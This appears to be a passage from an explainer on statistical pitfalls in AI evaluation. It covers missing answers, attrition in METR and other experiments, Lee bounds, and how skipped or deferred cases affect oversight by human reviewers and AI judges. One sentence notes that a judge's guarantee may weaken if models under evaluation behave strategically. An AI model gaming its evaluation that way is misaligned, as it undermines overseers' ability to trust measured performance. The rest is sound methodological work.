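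Some testing experts argue that a missing answer should never count as wrong. Others say that this is a decision about what the test should reward, which no analysis of missing data can settle. Both have a point, because whether to reward students for attempting hard questions is a scoring choice, but a claim about what they could have answered needs evidence about the questions they left blank. Publishing the ranking both with and without missing answers counted as wrong would show which countries' positions depend on the choice.

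### When to report a ranking as undecided

A ranking is undecided if the range for the difference between two systems' scores includes zero, after allowing for both skipped items and sampling error. The evaluator has to choose the score before comparing the systems, because two systems can be clearly ranked on one score and not on another.

For full-answer accuracy on the invented test, the selective system's lead over the answer-all system could be:

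| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Selective minus answer-all (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the skipped questions | −13.4 to +16.6 |
| All the assumptions used earlier to narrow the bounds | −5.9 to +4.0 |
| Forced answers to a random 60 of the 300 skipped questions | −5.2 to +1.4 |
| Forced answers to all 300 | −2.0 |

The first three rows don't show which system ranks higher. The last row does for these 1,000 questions, provided that forcing a system to answer doesn't change its answer, but it doesn't establish the ranking for the larger pool the questions came from. For example, if exactly one of the two systems is right on 300 of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference between them is −5.4 to +1.4 points, which includes zero. At that rate of disagreement, the test would need about 3,000 questions for a two-point gap to exceed the margin of error.

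At 70% coverage, the comparison doesn't have to allow for missing answers. The answer-all system gets 43 more questions right per 1,000, and with the same amount of disagreement between the systems, the interval for its lead is 0.9 to 7.7 points. An evaluator could report that the answer-all system is better when both answer 70% of questions, but that it is unclear which would do better if both had to answer everything.

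The interval should be for the difference between the two systems. Their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because both systems were given the same questions and tended to do worse on the same ones. Comparing many systems also requires a stricter test. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. Traub and colleagues used Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Systems that don't differ significantly after this correction should share a rank.

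## Comparing groups of people when some drop out

An evaluator can give every AI system the same items. Testing whether AI help makes human raters more accurate is harder, because a person who judges an item both with and without help will remember the first judgement. Evaluators therefore usually assign people or items to two groups at random, provide help for one group and compare the results.

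Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, even in ways that nobody recorded. But this applies only to the full groups as originally assigned. If people or tasks leave the study after assignment, which is called attrition, what remains of the groups may no longer be alike.

Suppose one group of raters has AI help and another doesn't, and the least careful quarter of each group quits. Accuracy rises in both groups, and the comparison is still fair for the raters who stay. If only the group without AI help loses its least careful raters, the help will look less useful than it is.

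### Online experiments with false findings

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of participants dropped out of standard psychology experiments they ran online. They also showed that dropout could produce absurd results. In one experiment, some people wrote about eyeliner and others about aftershave. The eyeliner group weighed around 23 pounds less, according to Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, a news article about the research. Many people had quit when they saw the task, and the remaining participants were 43% women in the eyeliner group and 30% women in the aftershave group.

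Adjusting for gender would probably not have fixed this. American men weigh roughly 30 pounds more than women on average, so a 13-point difference in the share of women explains only about 4 of the 23 pounds. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

Another false result was more believable. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked everyone again. Explaining seemed to make people more supportive of gun restrictions. But 36% of those asked to write dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the other group. Comparing the first round of answers could have revealed the problem, because the people who stayed in the two groups held different positions before anyone wrote an explanation.

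Zhou and Fishbach cut dropout by about half by explaining why finishing mattered and having people write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. But reducing dropout doesn't necessarily make it equal across groups. In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated a study in which some people wrote about times when resources were scarce and others wrote about what they had done last week. More people quit the scarcity task, and those who quit seem to have been the careful ones. Among those who stayed, 23.4% of the scarcity group gave careless written answers, compared with 11.1% of the other group. That difference could explain the effect they were trying to reproduce.

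Joe and Leif then ran a new version with 2,101 people, in which half had to do a tedious counting task *before* random assignment, so that likely quitters would leave early. Dropout fell sharply, but many more people still left the scarcity group than the other group. The original researchers replied that in their own data, careless answers were about equally common in both groups.

A labelling project could have the same problem if only one group of raters has to explain each judgement. Careful raters may leave because writing the explanations takes too long, while careless ones type a few words and stay.

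### METR's study of software developers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into selection problems when it tested whether AI tools make software developers faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers the results of its second study unreliable.

The study began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had also taken part in the first study. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long the task took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

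| Study | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means developers were faster with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second study doesn't clearly show a speed-up.

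METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the study measured. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the study was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR believes the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI, but that the cut in participants' pay probably contributed.

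The effect is not necessarily much larger. METR notes that the selection seems to involve only a minority of developers and tasks. Developers also held back tasks on which they *expected* AI to save time, but METR's first study found that their estimates of the savings can be quite unreliable.

The public data allow a rough check of those expectations, because developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before METR assigned it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, but TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

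TFD also tried assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped the missing ones about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the speed-up to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could matter and shouldn't replace METR's estimate.

### Tasks held back and tasks left unfinished

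Because developers never submitted some tasks, the result describes a narrower range of developers and tasks. The missing tasks don't make the comparison unfair, because developers held them back before METR decided which tasks could use AI. The estimate can still be right for the tasks that developers submitted.

Assigned tasks that developers never finished are a more serious problem. METR reports that some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. This attrition can bias the result even for the submitted tasks.

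Suppose AI has no effect on speed. Developers are assigned 100 tasks with AI and 100 without it, and in each group half the tasks take 2 hours and half take 10. They finish every task with AI but abandon half of the long ones without it. The finished tasks then average 6 hours with AI and 4.7 hours without it, so AI seems to make tasks take 29% longer. If developers had instead held back every long task before assignment, both averages would have been 2 hours. The study would have correctly found no effect on short tasks, but it would not have measured the effect on long ones.

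An evaluator should report how many assigned tasks each group finished and record how long people spent on each task they abandoned. That time is the minimum the task would have taken them to finish.

METR also had trouble measuring time on finished tasks. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long the original task took. Others told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

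### METR's new designs

METR planned several alternatives, and each leaves some of the problem in place:

| Design | How it could help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people hold back tasks or leave them unfinished | Keen AI users may still refuse to take part |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers can't choose which tasks to submit | The task may not resemble their usual work |
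| Assigning each developer to use AI always or never | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Questionnaires and records of AI use | Nobody has to work without AI | There is no randomised comparison |

In May 2026, METR used a survey that asked separately about speed and value. The two can differ because a developer may finish many more tasks with AI, but mostly ones that weren't worth doing before.

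A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of working time for the same task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

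Since everyone had an AI model, nobody had to refuse or quit to avoid working without one. But the 1.8 figure is one model's advantage over another on a single task, so it can't replace the estimates from the earlier studies, which compared working with AI to working without it.

### Lee's trimming bounds

Most studies will still have some attrition, but the evaluator can estimate upper and lower limits for the effect. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) does this by trimming the group with more results until the two groups are comparable.

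Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 100 items to raters with AI help and another 100 to raters without it:

| | With AI help | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Judged | 80 | 60 |
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Accuracy on judged items | 85% | 80% |

The plain difference is +5 points. But raters with help judged 20 more items, which may have been unusually easy or unusually hard.

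Lee's method assumes that the help never causes a skip, so any item that raters would judge without help they would also judge with it. Apart from chance, the 80 items then consist of 60 that raters would have judged either way and 20 that they judged only because they had help. In general, the share to trim is

p = (q₁ − q₀) / q₁

where q₁ is the share of items judged in the group that judged more and q₀ is the share in the other group. Here *p* is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 25%.

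The evaluator doesn't know which 20 items to remove, so they try both extremes:

- **Remove 20 right judgements.** That leaves 48 right out of 60, or 80%, the same as without help. The difference is 0.
- **Remove all 12 wrong judgements and 8 right ones.** That leaves 60 right out of 60, or 100%. The difference is +20 points.

The help therefore raises accuracy by 0 to 20 points on items that raters would judge with or without it. Allowing for sampling error with Imbens and Manski's method gives a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +28 points. With 1,000 items in each group, the interval would be about −4 to +23.

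Worst-case bounds instead give a range for how much the help would change accuracy if raters had to judge every item. Accuracy on all 100 items is between 68% and 88% with help and between 48% and 88% without it, so the difference is between −20 and +40 percentage points. Lee's bounds are narrower partly because they exclude the items that raters would skip in at least one condition.

An evaluator who only wants to know how many more items raters get right with help needs neither calculation. Raters got 68 of the 100 assigned items right with help and 48 without it. Both scores are out of all assigned items, so skipping doesn't bias the 20-point gain.

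Lee's bounds could also apply to METR's unfinished tasks if developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. The bounds can't help with tasks developers never submitted, because those tasks are missing from both groups.

### When help causes skips

The assumption that help never causes a skip can easily fail. An AI assistant may point out an ambiguity a rater had missed, and the rater may then skip an item they would otherwise have judged. A rater may also skip when the assistant's answer contradicts their own.

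Lee explains that the data can't fully test this assumption. A partial check is possible when both groups judge the same share of items. If the assumption holds, the judged items should have similar recorded features in both groups. If raters with help judged more legal texts and fewer medical ones than raters without it, the help probably caused some skips and prevented others.

Equal dropout therefore doesn't rule out selection bias. Suppose help leads raters to judge 10 hard items they would otherwise have skipped, and to skip 10 easy ones they would otherwise have judged. Both groups will judge the same number of items, so Lee's method would trim nothing, even though the two sets of items are different.

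Lee also describes bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't need the assumption, provided the shares of items judged in the two groups add up to more than 100%. In the invented case, raters with help skipped 20 of their 100 items. They would have skipped at most about 20 of the 60 items judged without help, which leaves at least 40 that raters would judge either way. The same reasoning gives at least 40 of the 80 items judged with help. Each group had 12 wrong judgements, so accuracy on these 40 items could be from 70% to 100% in either group. The difference could be from −30 to +30 points, a range too wide to show whether the help works.

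An evaluator may be able to keep the assumption by applying it separately to different kinds of items. For example, if help leads raters to judge more long documents but skip more medical ones, the evaluator could trim the group with help for long documents and the group without help for medical ones. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) recommends economist Vira Semenova's version of the method for cases like this, where the direction of the effect depends on recorded features.

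### Lee bounds in practice

Lee developed the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised study had compared applicants who could join with applicants who couldn't, but wages were available only for people with jobs. Four years later, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group were working. Lee removed 6.8% of the wage records from the programme group and estimated that the programme's effect on pay was between about −2% and +9%. The worst-case bounds ran from about −75% to +80%.

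Lee's bounds were much narrower because their width depends mainly on the *difference* between the shares of wages missing in the two groups. At week 90, about 54% of wages were missing, but the bounds were only 4.2% to 4.3%. This precision depends on the assumption that the programme affected employment in only one direction, and would be misleading if the programme had helped some people find jobs while leading others to leave work for further education.

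*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on how 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap used AI at work. All of them had Microsoft Copilot. In the first task, pairs wrote a plan for adopting AI. Half of the pairs could work however they liked, and the other half had to discuss the plan in a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

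In the group that could work freely, 93 of 97 pairs produced a document, compared with only 71 of 97 in the group that had to follow the required procedure. The procedure also lowered the average score by 4.96 points out of 22. Trimming 23.7% of the freely working pairs gave bounds on the effect of −7.01 to −3.34 points, so unequal dropout alone doesn't explain the lower quality.

In the second task, employees worked alone. Of those trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", 55% produced no document, compared with 37% of those with ordinary training. Among those who did produce one, 77.0% of the first group and 61.8% of the second got a perfect score. The Lee bounds for the difference were −10 to +31 points, so the 15-point difference could come entirely from who finished.

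Lee bounds account only for missing results. All the freely working pairs took part in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so tiredness could have contributed to the first result. The AI model that graded the documents also tended to score longer ones higher, and the freely working pairs wrote more. When Farach and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference shrank to 3.34 points.

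### Human times based only on successful attempts

Attrition can also affect comparisons between people and AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), METR originally calculated the human time for a task by averaging only the successful attempts.

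Leaving out failures probably makes the human times too short. Suppose ten people try a task. Six finish in an average of 4 hours, and the other four give up but would have needed 12 hours each. The average for successful attempts is 4 hours, while the average for everyone would have been 7.2. An AI model that completes the task gets credit for a 4-hour task instead of a 7.2-hour one, so its estimated time horizon is too short.

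When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. The rate of progress was much less sensitive, as the time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the available data whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the human times would be too short mainly for hard tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The true horizons would then be growing faster than METR estimated.

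## Judging oversight when doubtful cases are skipped or passed on

Oversight here means people or AI judges checking the outputs of AI systems. A company might have reviewers read a chatbot's replies before customers see them, or use one language model to look for errors in another's work. Reviewers skip some outputs they are unsure about, and those outputs can still be faulty. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many faults the whole process stops, including faults in outputs the first reviewer skipped.

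### One reviewer and 100 faults

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. A reviewer skips 200 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and judges the other 800. The reviewer catches 45 of the 50 faults in those 800 and reports a detection rate of 90%. If the company releases the skipped outputs, 55 faulty outputs reach users, and the review has caught only 45% of all the faults.

The reviewer skipped only a fifth of the outputs, but that fifth contained half of the faults. Write *k* for the share of all faults that are in skipped outputs, *d₁* for the first reviewer's detection rate on judged outputs, and *d₂* for the share of skipped faults that somebody else catches. Detection over all faults is then

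D = (1 − k)d₁ + kd₂

| What happens to the 200 skipped outputs | Share of all faults stopped |
|---|---|
| The company releases them | 45% |
| A second reviewer catches half of their faults | 70% |
| A second reviewer catches 90% of their faults | 90% |
| The company blocks them all | 95% |

The third row shows what a manager would predict by assuming that the second reviewer does as well on the skipped outputs as the first did on easier ones. If the second reviewer catches only half the faults, the prediction is 20 points too high. Blocking everything stops the most faults but also withholds 150 acceptable outputs.

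Plain accuracy is even less informative than the detection rate. If the first reviewer raised no false alarms, 795 of the 800 judgements were right, or 99.4%. A reviewer who approved all 800 without reading them would have caught nothing and still been right 93.8% of the time.

In a real project, an evaluator can estimate how many faults a reviewer missed by planting known faults among the outputs or having an expert recheck a random sample. The sample has to include approved and skipped outputs, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no missed faults.

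### AI judges that can answer "N/A"

An AI judge can pass on a doubtful case only if it recognizes the case as doubtful. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested this with judges that score a response to a question about an image from 1 to 10. They removed the question, the image or both, and measured how far the score fell on a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop to the minimum score).

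They then repeated the test with three judges that could answer "N/A" when a response was impossible to assess, and excluded those items from the score. The table covers the items with missing evidence. Its last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. It counts each "N/A" as a full drop, since declining to judge is sensible when the evidence is missing.

| Judge | Share answered "N/A" | Drop with no "N/A" option | Drop on items still scored | Drop if "N/A" counts as 1 |
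|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 54% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 10% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the "N/A" items made all three judges look worse, the reverse of the usual bias, because the excluded items were the ones on which the judges had detected the problem. When those "N/A" answers are counted as correct, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL do much better than they did without the "N/A" option, but LLaVA-Critic does not.

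All three judges remained unreliable on the items they still scored. GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" to 87% of items when both the question and the image were missing, but to only 9% when a black image replaced the real one. On the rest of the black-image items, its scores fell by an average of just 0.12. If a company sent every "N/A" to a person, that person would not see most of the black-image items, because GPT-5 mini had scored them.

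The high "N/A" rates apply only to items with missing evidence. The three judges declined between 6.5% and 26% of items over the whole benchmark, which includes many that a judge could still assess.

### Guarantees for the cases a judge keeps

Some methods let an AI judge skip doubtful cases and give a statistical guarantee for the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed one for judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. The judge keeps a pair only if its confidence is at least λ, and the guarantee is

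P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest rate of disagreement that the evaluator will accept. The evaluator chooses λ using pairs that people have already labelled, about 500 in the main experiments:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, so that the judge keeps only its most confident pairs.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on those pairs, and compute an upper confidence limit for the true rate.
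3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop at the last one before the upper limit exceeds α.

Suppose α is 10% and the judge keeps 200 of the labelled pairs at some threshold. If it disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%), the 90% upper limit is about 9% and the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 16 (8%), the limit is about 11% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is below 10%.

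Jung and colleagues used a chain of three models, in which a stronger model gets the pairs that a cheaper one is unsure about. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the chain met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, close to the rate the method guarantees. But it judged only 55.7% of the pairs. Agreement of 90% on those pairs guarantees agreement on only about 50% of all pairs, the same as tossing a coin. Agreement across all pairs is probably higher, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

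| Claim about the judge | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| It agrees with the human majority on at least 90% of kept pairs | Yes, for at least nine in ten sets of labelled pairs |
| It does so on every kind of kept pair | No, the 90% is an average |
| It would agree with people on the pairs it skipped | No |
| The human majority is right | No |
| It will do as well on new material | Only if the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones |

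The last limit may be less serious than it looks. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, the method met its target in more than 90% of runs. The skipped pairs are a bigger concern, because people also find them harder to judge. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the judges kept, compared with 81.5% on pairs the judges skipped.

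Agreement can also be the wrong thing to guarantee for oversight. In the invented example, the reviewer who approved all 800 outputs would agree with a perfect answer key 93.8% of the time, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, but would catch no faults. An evaluator who cares about faults should use outputs with known faults to set a limit on the share of *faulty* outputs that the judge approves, and should count skipped faults separately.

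Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, present a newer method that guarantees a limit on the judge's error rate and usually keeps more pairs than simpler calibration does. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the results, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first gets a low confidence score. With errors limited to 10%, the method kept between 25% and 98% of pairs, depending on the model and the benchmark. With a 5% limit, the smallest model kept only 1.8% of pairs on one benchmark. The limit holds on average over possible sets of labelled pairs, so the threshold from a particular set can lead to an error rate above it. Badshah and colleagues left out ties, and they warn that the guarantee may weaken if the material changes or the models under evaluation behave strategically.

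A guaranteed rate, like accuracy on answered items, means little unless coverage is reported with it. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) reports both the share of pairs the judge accepted and accuracy over all pairs, accepted or not.

### How well people judge the cases passed to them

Most of these systems hand the skipped cases to a person. Developers often estimate the combined accuracy from judgements that people made earlier, without any AI system involved. This estimate can be wrong because the skipped cases are harder than average, and because people may judge differently when they know an AI system has declined a case.

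Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found at Google DeepMind that human raters were less accurate on the cases an AI rater was unsure about. People and the AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses for factual errors. The majority verdict of the human raters was right on 80.6% of all sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 on which the AI rater had low confidence. (An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so raters couldn't raise these figures by choosing it.) Using the human verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI rater's verdicts on the other 1,638 gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Someone who assumed that people would be right on 80.6% of those 280 would have predicted 90.6%.

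#### Telling people that the AI system deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied how the message people see when an AI system hands them a decision affects their judgements. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80, leaving the decision to a person.

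Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when a message told them only that the AI system had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photo. Showing the AI system's prediction made people less accurate on average. When the prediction was wrong and appeared without a deferral message, accuracy fell to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% for the same kind of photo under the other messages.

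Volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these photos were right 96.1% of the time. The difference between 96.1% and 58.4% doesn't only reflect how much harder the deferred photos were, because the participants were different people and the researchers chose photos so that the AI system was wrong on half of them. But people and the AI system tended to get the same photos wrong. Without seeing its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photos it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

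#### Clinicians who missed more treatments

A deferral message can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, a message saying that the model had deferred replaced each wrong prediction and a few right ones.

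The table shows the clinicians' decisions on conditions for which the model was wrong or would have deferred.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing wrong predictions, mainly because it prevented unneeded treatment. But when the model deferred, clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without the model. The fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. If a second reviewer's miss rate rose by the same 11 points in the invented oversight example, the reviewer would miss five or six more of the 50 skipped faults.

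Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians also saw predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the deferred one. That could explain why the deferral message did harm here but helped with the Serengeti photos, which each needed only one decision. The order of the cases may also have contributed, since every clinician did the cases without AI first.

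The result suggests a risk for any AI judge that checks an output for several kinds of fault. If the judge flags a privacy problem but declines to assess the medical advice, the reviewer may look less closely at the advice.

#### What to show the reviewer

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, describes workflows in which human moderators receive hard cases along with a model's reasons. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help on sentences passed on to human raters, and their results suggest caution about showing those reasons. When raters saw the AI rater's overall verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. Only search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

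With that help and a majority vote of the raters, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this increase, because some raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced raters with no help brought combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the full AI output with its verdict and confidence made them perform worse.

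#### When one kind of case dominates

The kinds of cases passed on can matter too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that automated systems tend to pass on rare kinds of cases far more often than common ones. With chest X-rays, systems that passed on about 10% of all cases passed on 38% to 48% of those in the rare class.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People who got a balanced set were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies, but people whose set was 90% smooth were right on only 62%. An exploratory analysis suggests that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Research on airport screening found a different problem, that people miss dangerous objects because the objects are rare. An evaluator should therefore measure misses and false alarms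 separately, using the mix of cases that reviewers will get.

Content moderation needs more tests of this kind. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a model to predict when a language model's moderation decisions need human review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses patterns of disagreement between AI agents to find posts that people also disagree about. It does not study how well human reviewers handle the posts it would send them, and leaves that to future work.

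### When skipping is good practice

A careful reviewer should skip doubtful cases if those cases then get better scrutiny than that reviewer would have given them. Under that condition, one reviewer's low detection rate is weak evidence of how well a process with several reviewers works. The second reviewer's detection rate should be compared with how the first would have done on the same skipped outputs, rather than with the 90% the first achieved on easier ones.

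Suppose the first reviewer would have caught 20 of the 50 faults in the 200 skipped outputs if required to judge them, bringing total detection to 65%. Passing those outputs to a second reviewer who catches 25 raises the total to 70%, so allowing skips helps. If the second reviewer caught only 15, the total would be 60%, and it would be better not to allow skips.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was right on 60.5% of the 280 passed-on sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. Passing those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, with people checking only 15% of all sentences. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff from among the best-performing ones on the same data, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. Their main figures measure accuracy, so they don't show what share of the false sentences the combined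 process caught.

To show that skipping improves oversight, an evaluator would need to report:

| Figure | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Share of outputs skipped | 20% |
| Share of skipped outputs that are faulty | 25% (6.25% of judged ones) |
| First reviewer's detection on judged outputs | 90% |
| First reviewer's detection on skipped outputs when required to judge them | 40% |
| Second reviewer's detection on skipped outputs, with the real hand-over message | 50% |
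| Detection over all faults | 70% |

The report should also state how many false alarms occur at each stage, since a second reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. If the second reviewer also skips some outputs and the company releases them, the evaluator should count any faults in those outputs as missed.

How the evaluator picks the difficult cases also affects the comparison. If a project sends an AI judge only the items on which its human raters disagreed, the raters' agreement on those items will be low partly because of that selection. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that such selection can make even another human judge appear to do better than the original raters. Raters whose answers played no part in choosing the items would give a fairer standard.

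These comparisons need many faults. With only 50 skipped faults, the second reviewer's 50% detection rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, which alone gives total detection a margin of about seven points. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing detection rates of 50% and 40%, an evaluator would need about 390 faults for each reviewer if the two judged different outputs.
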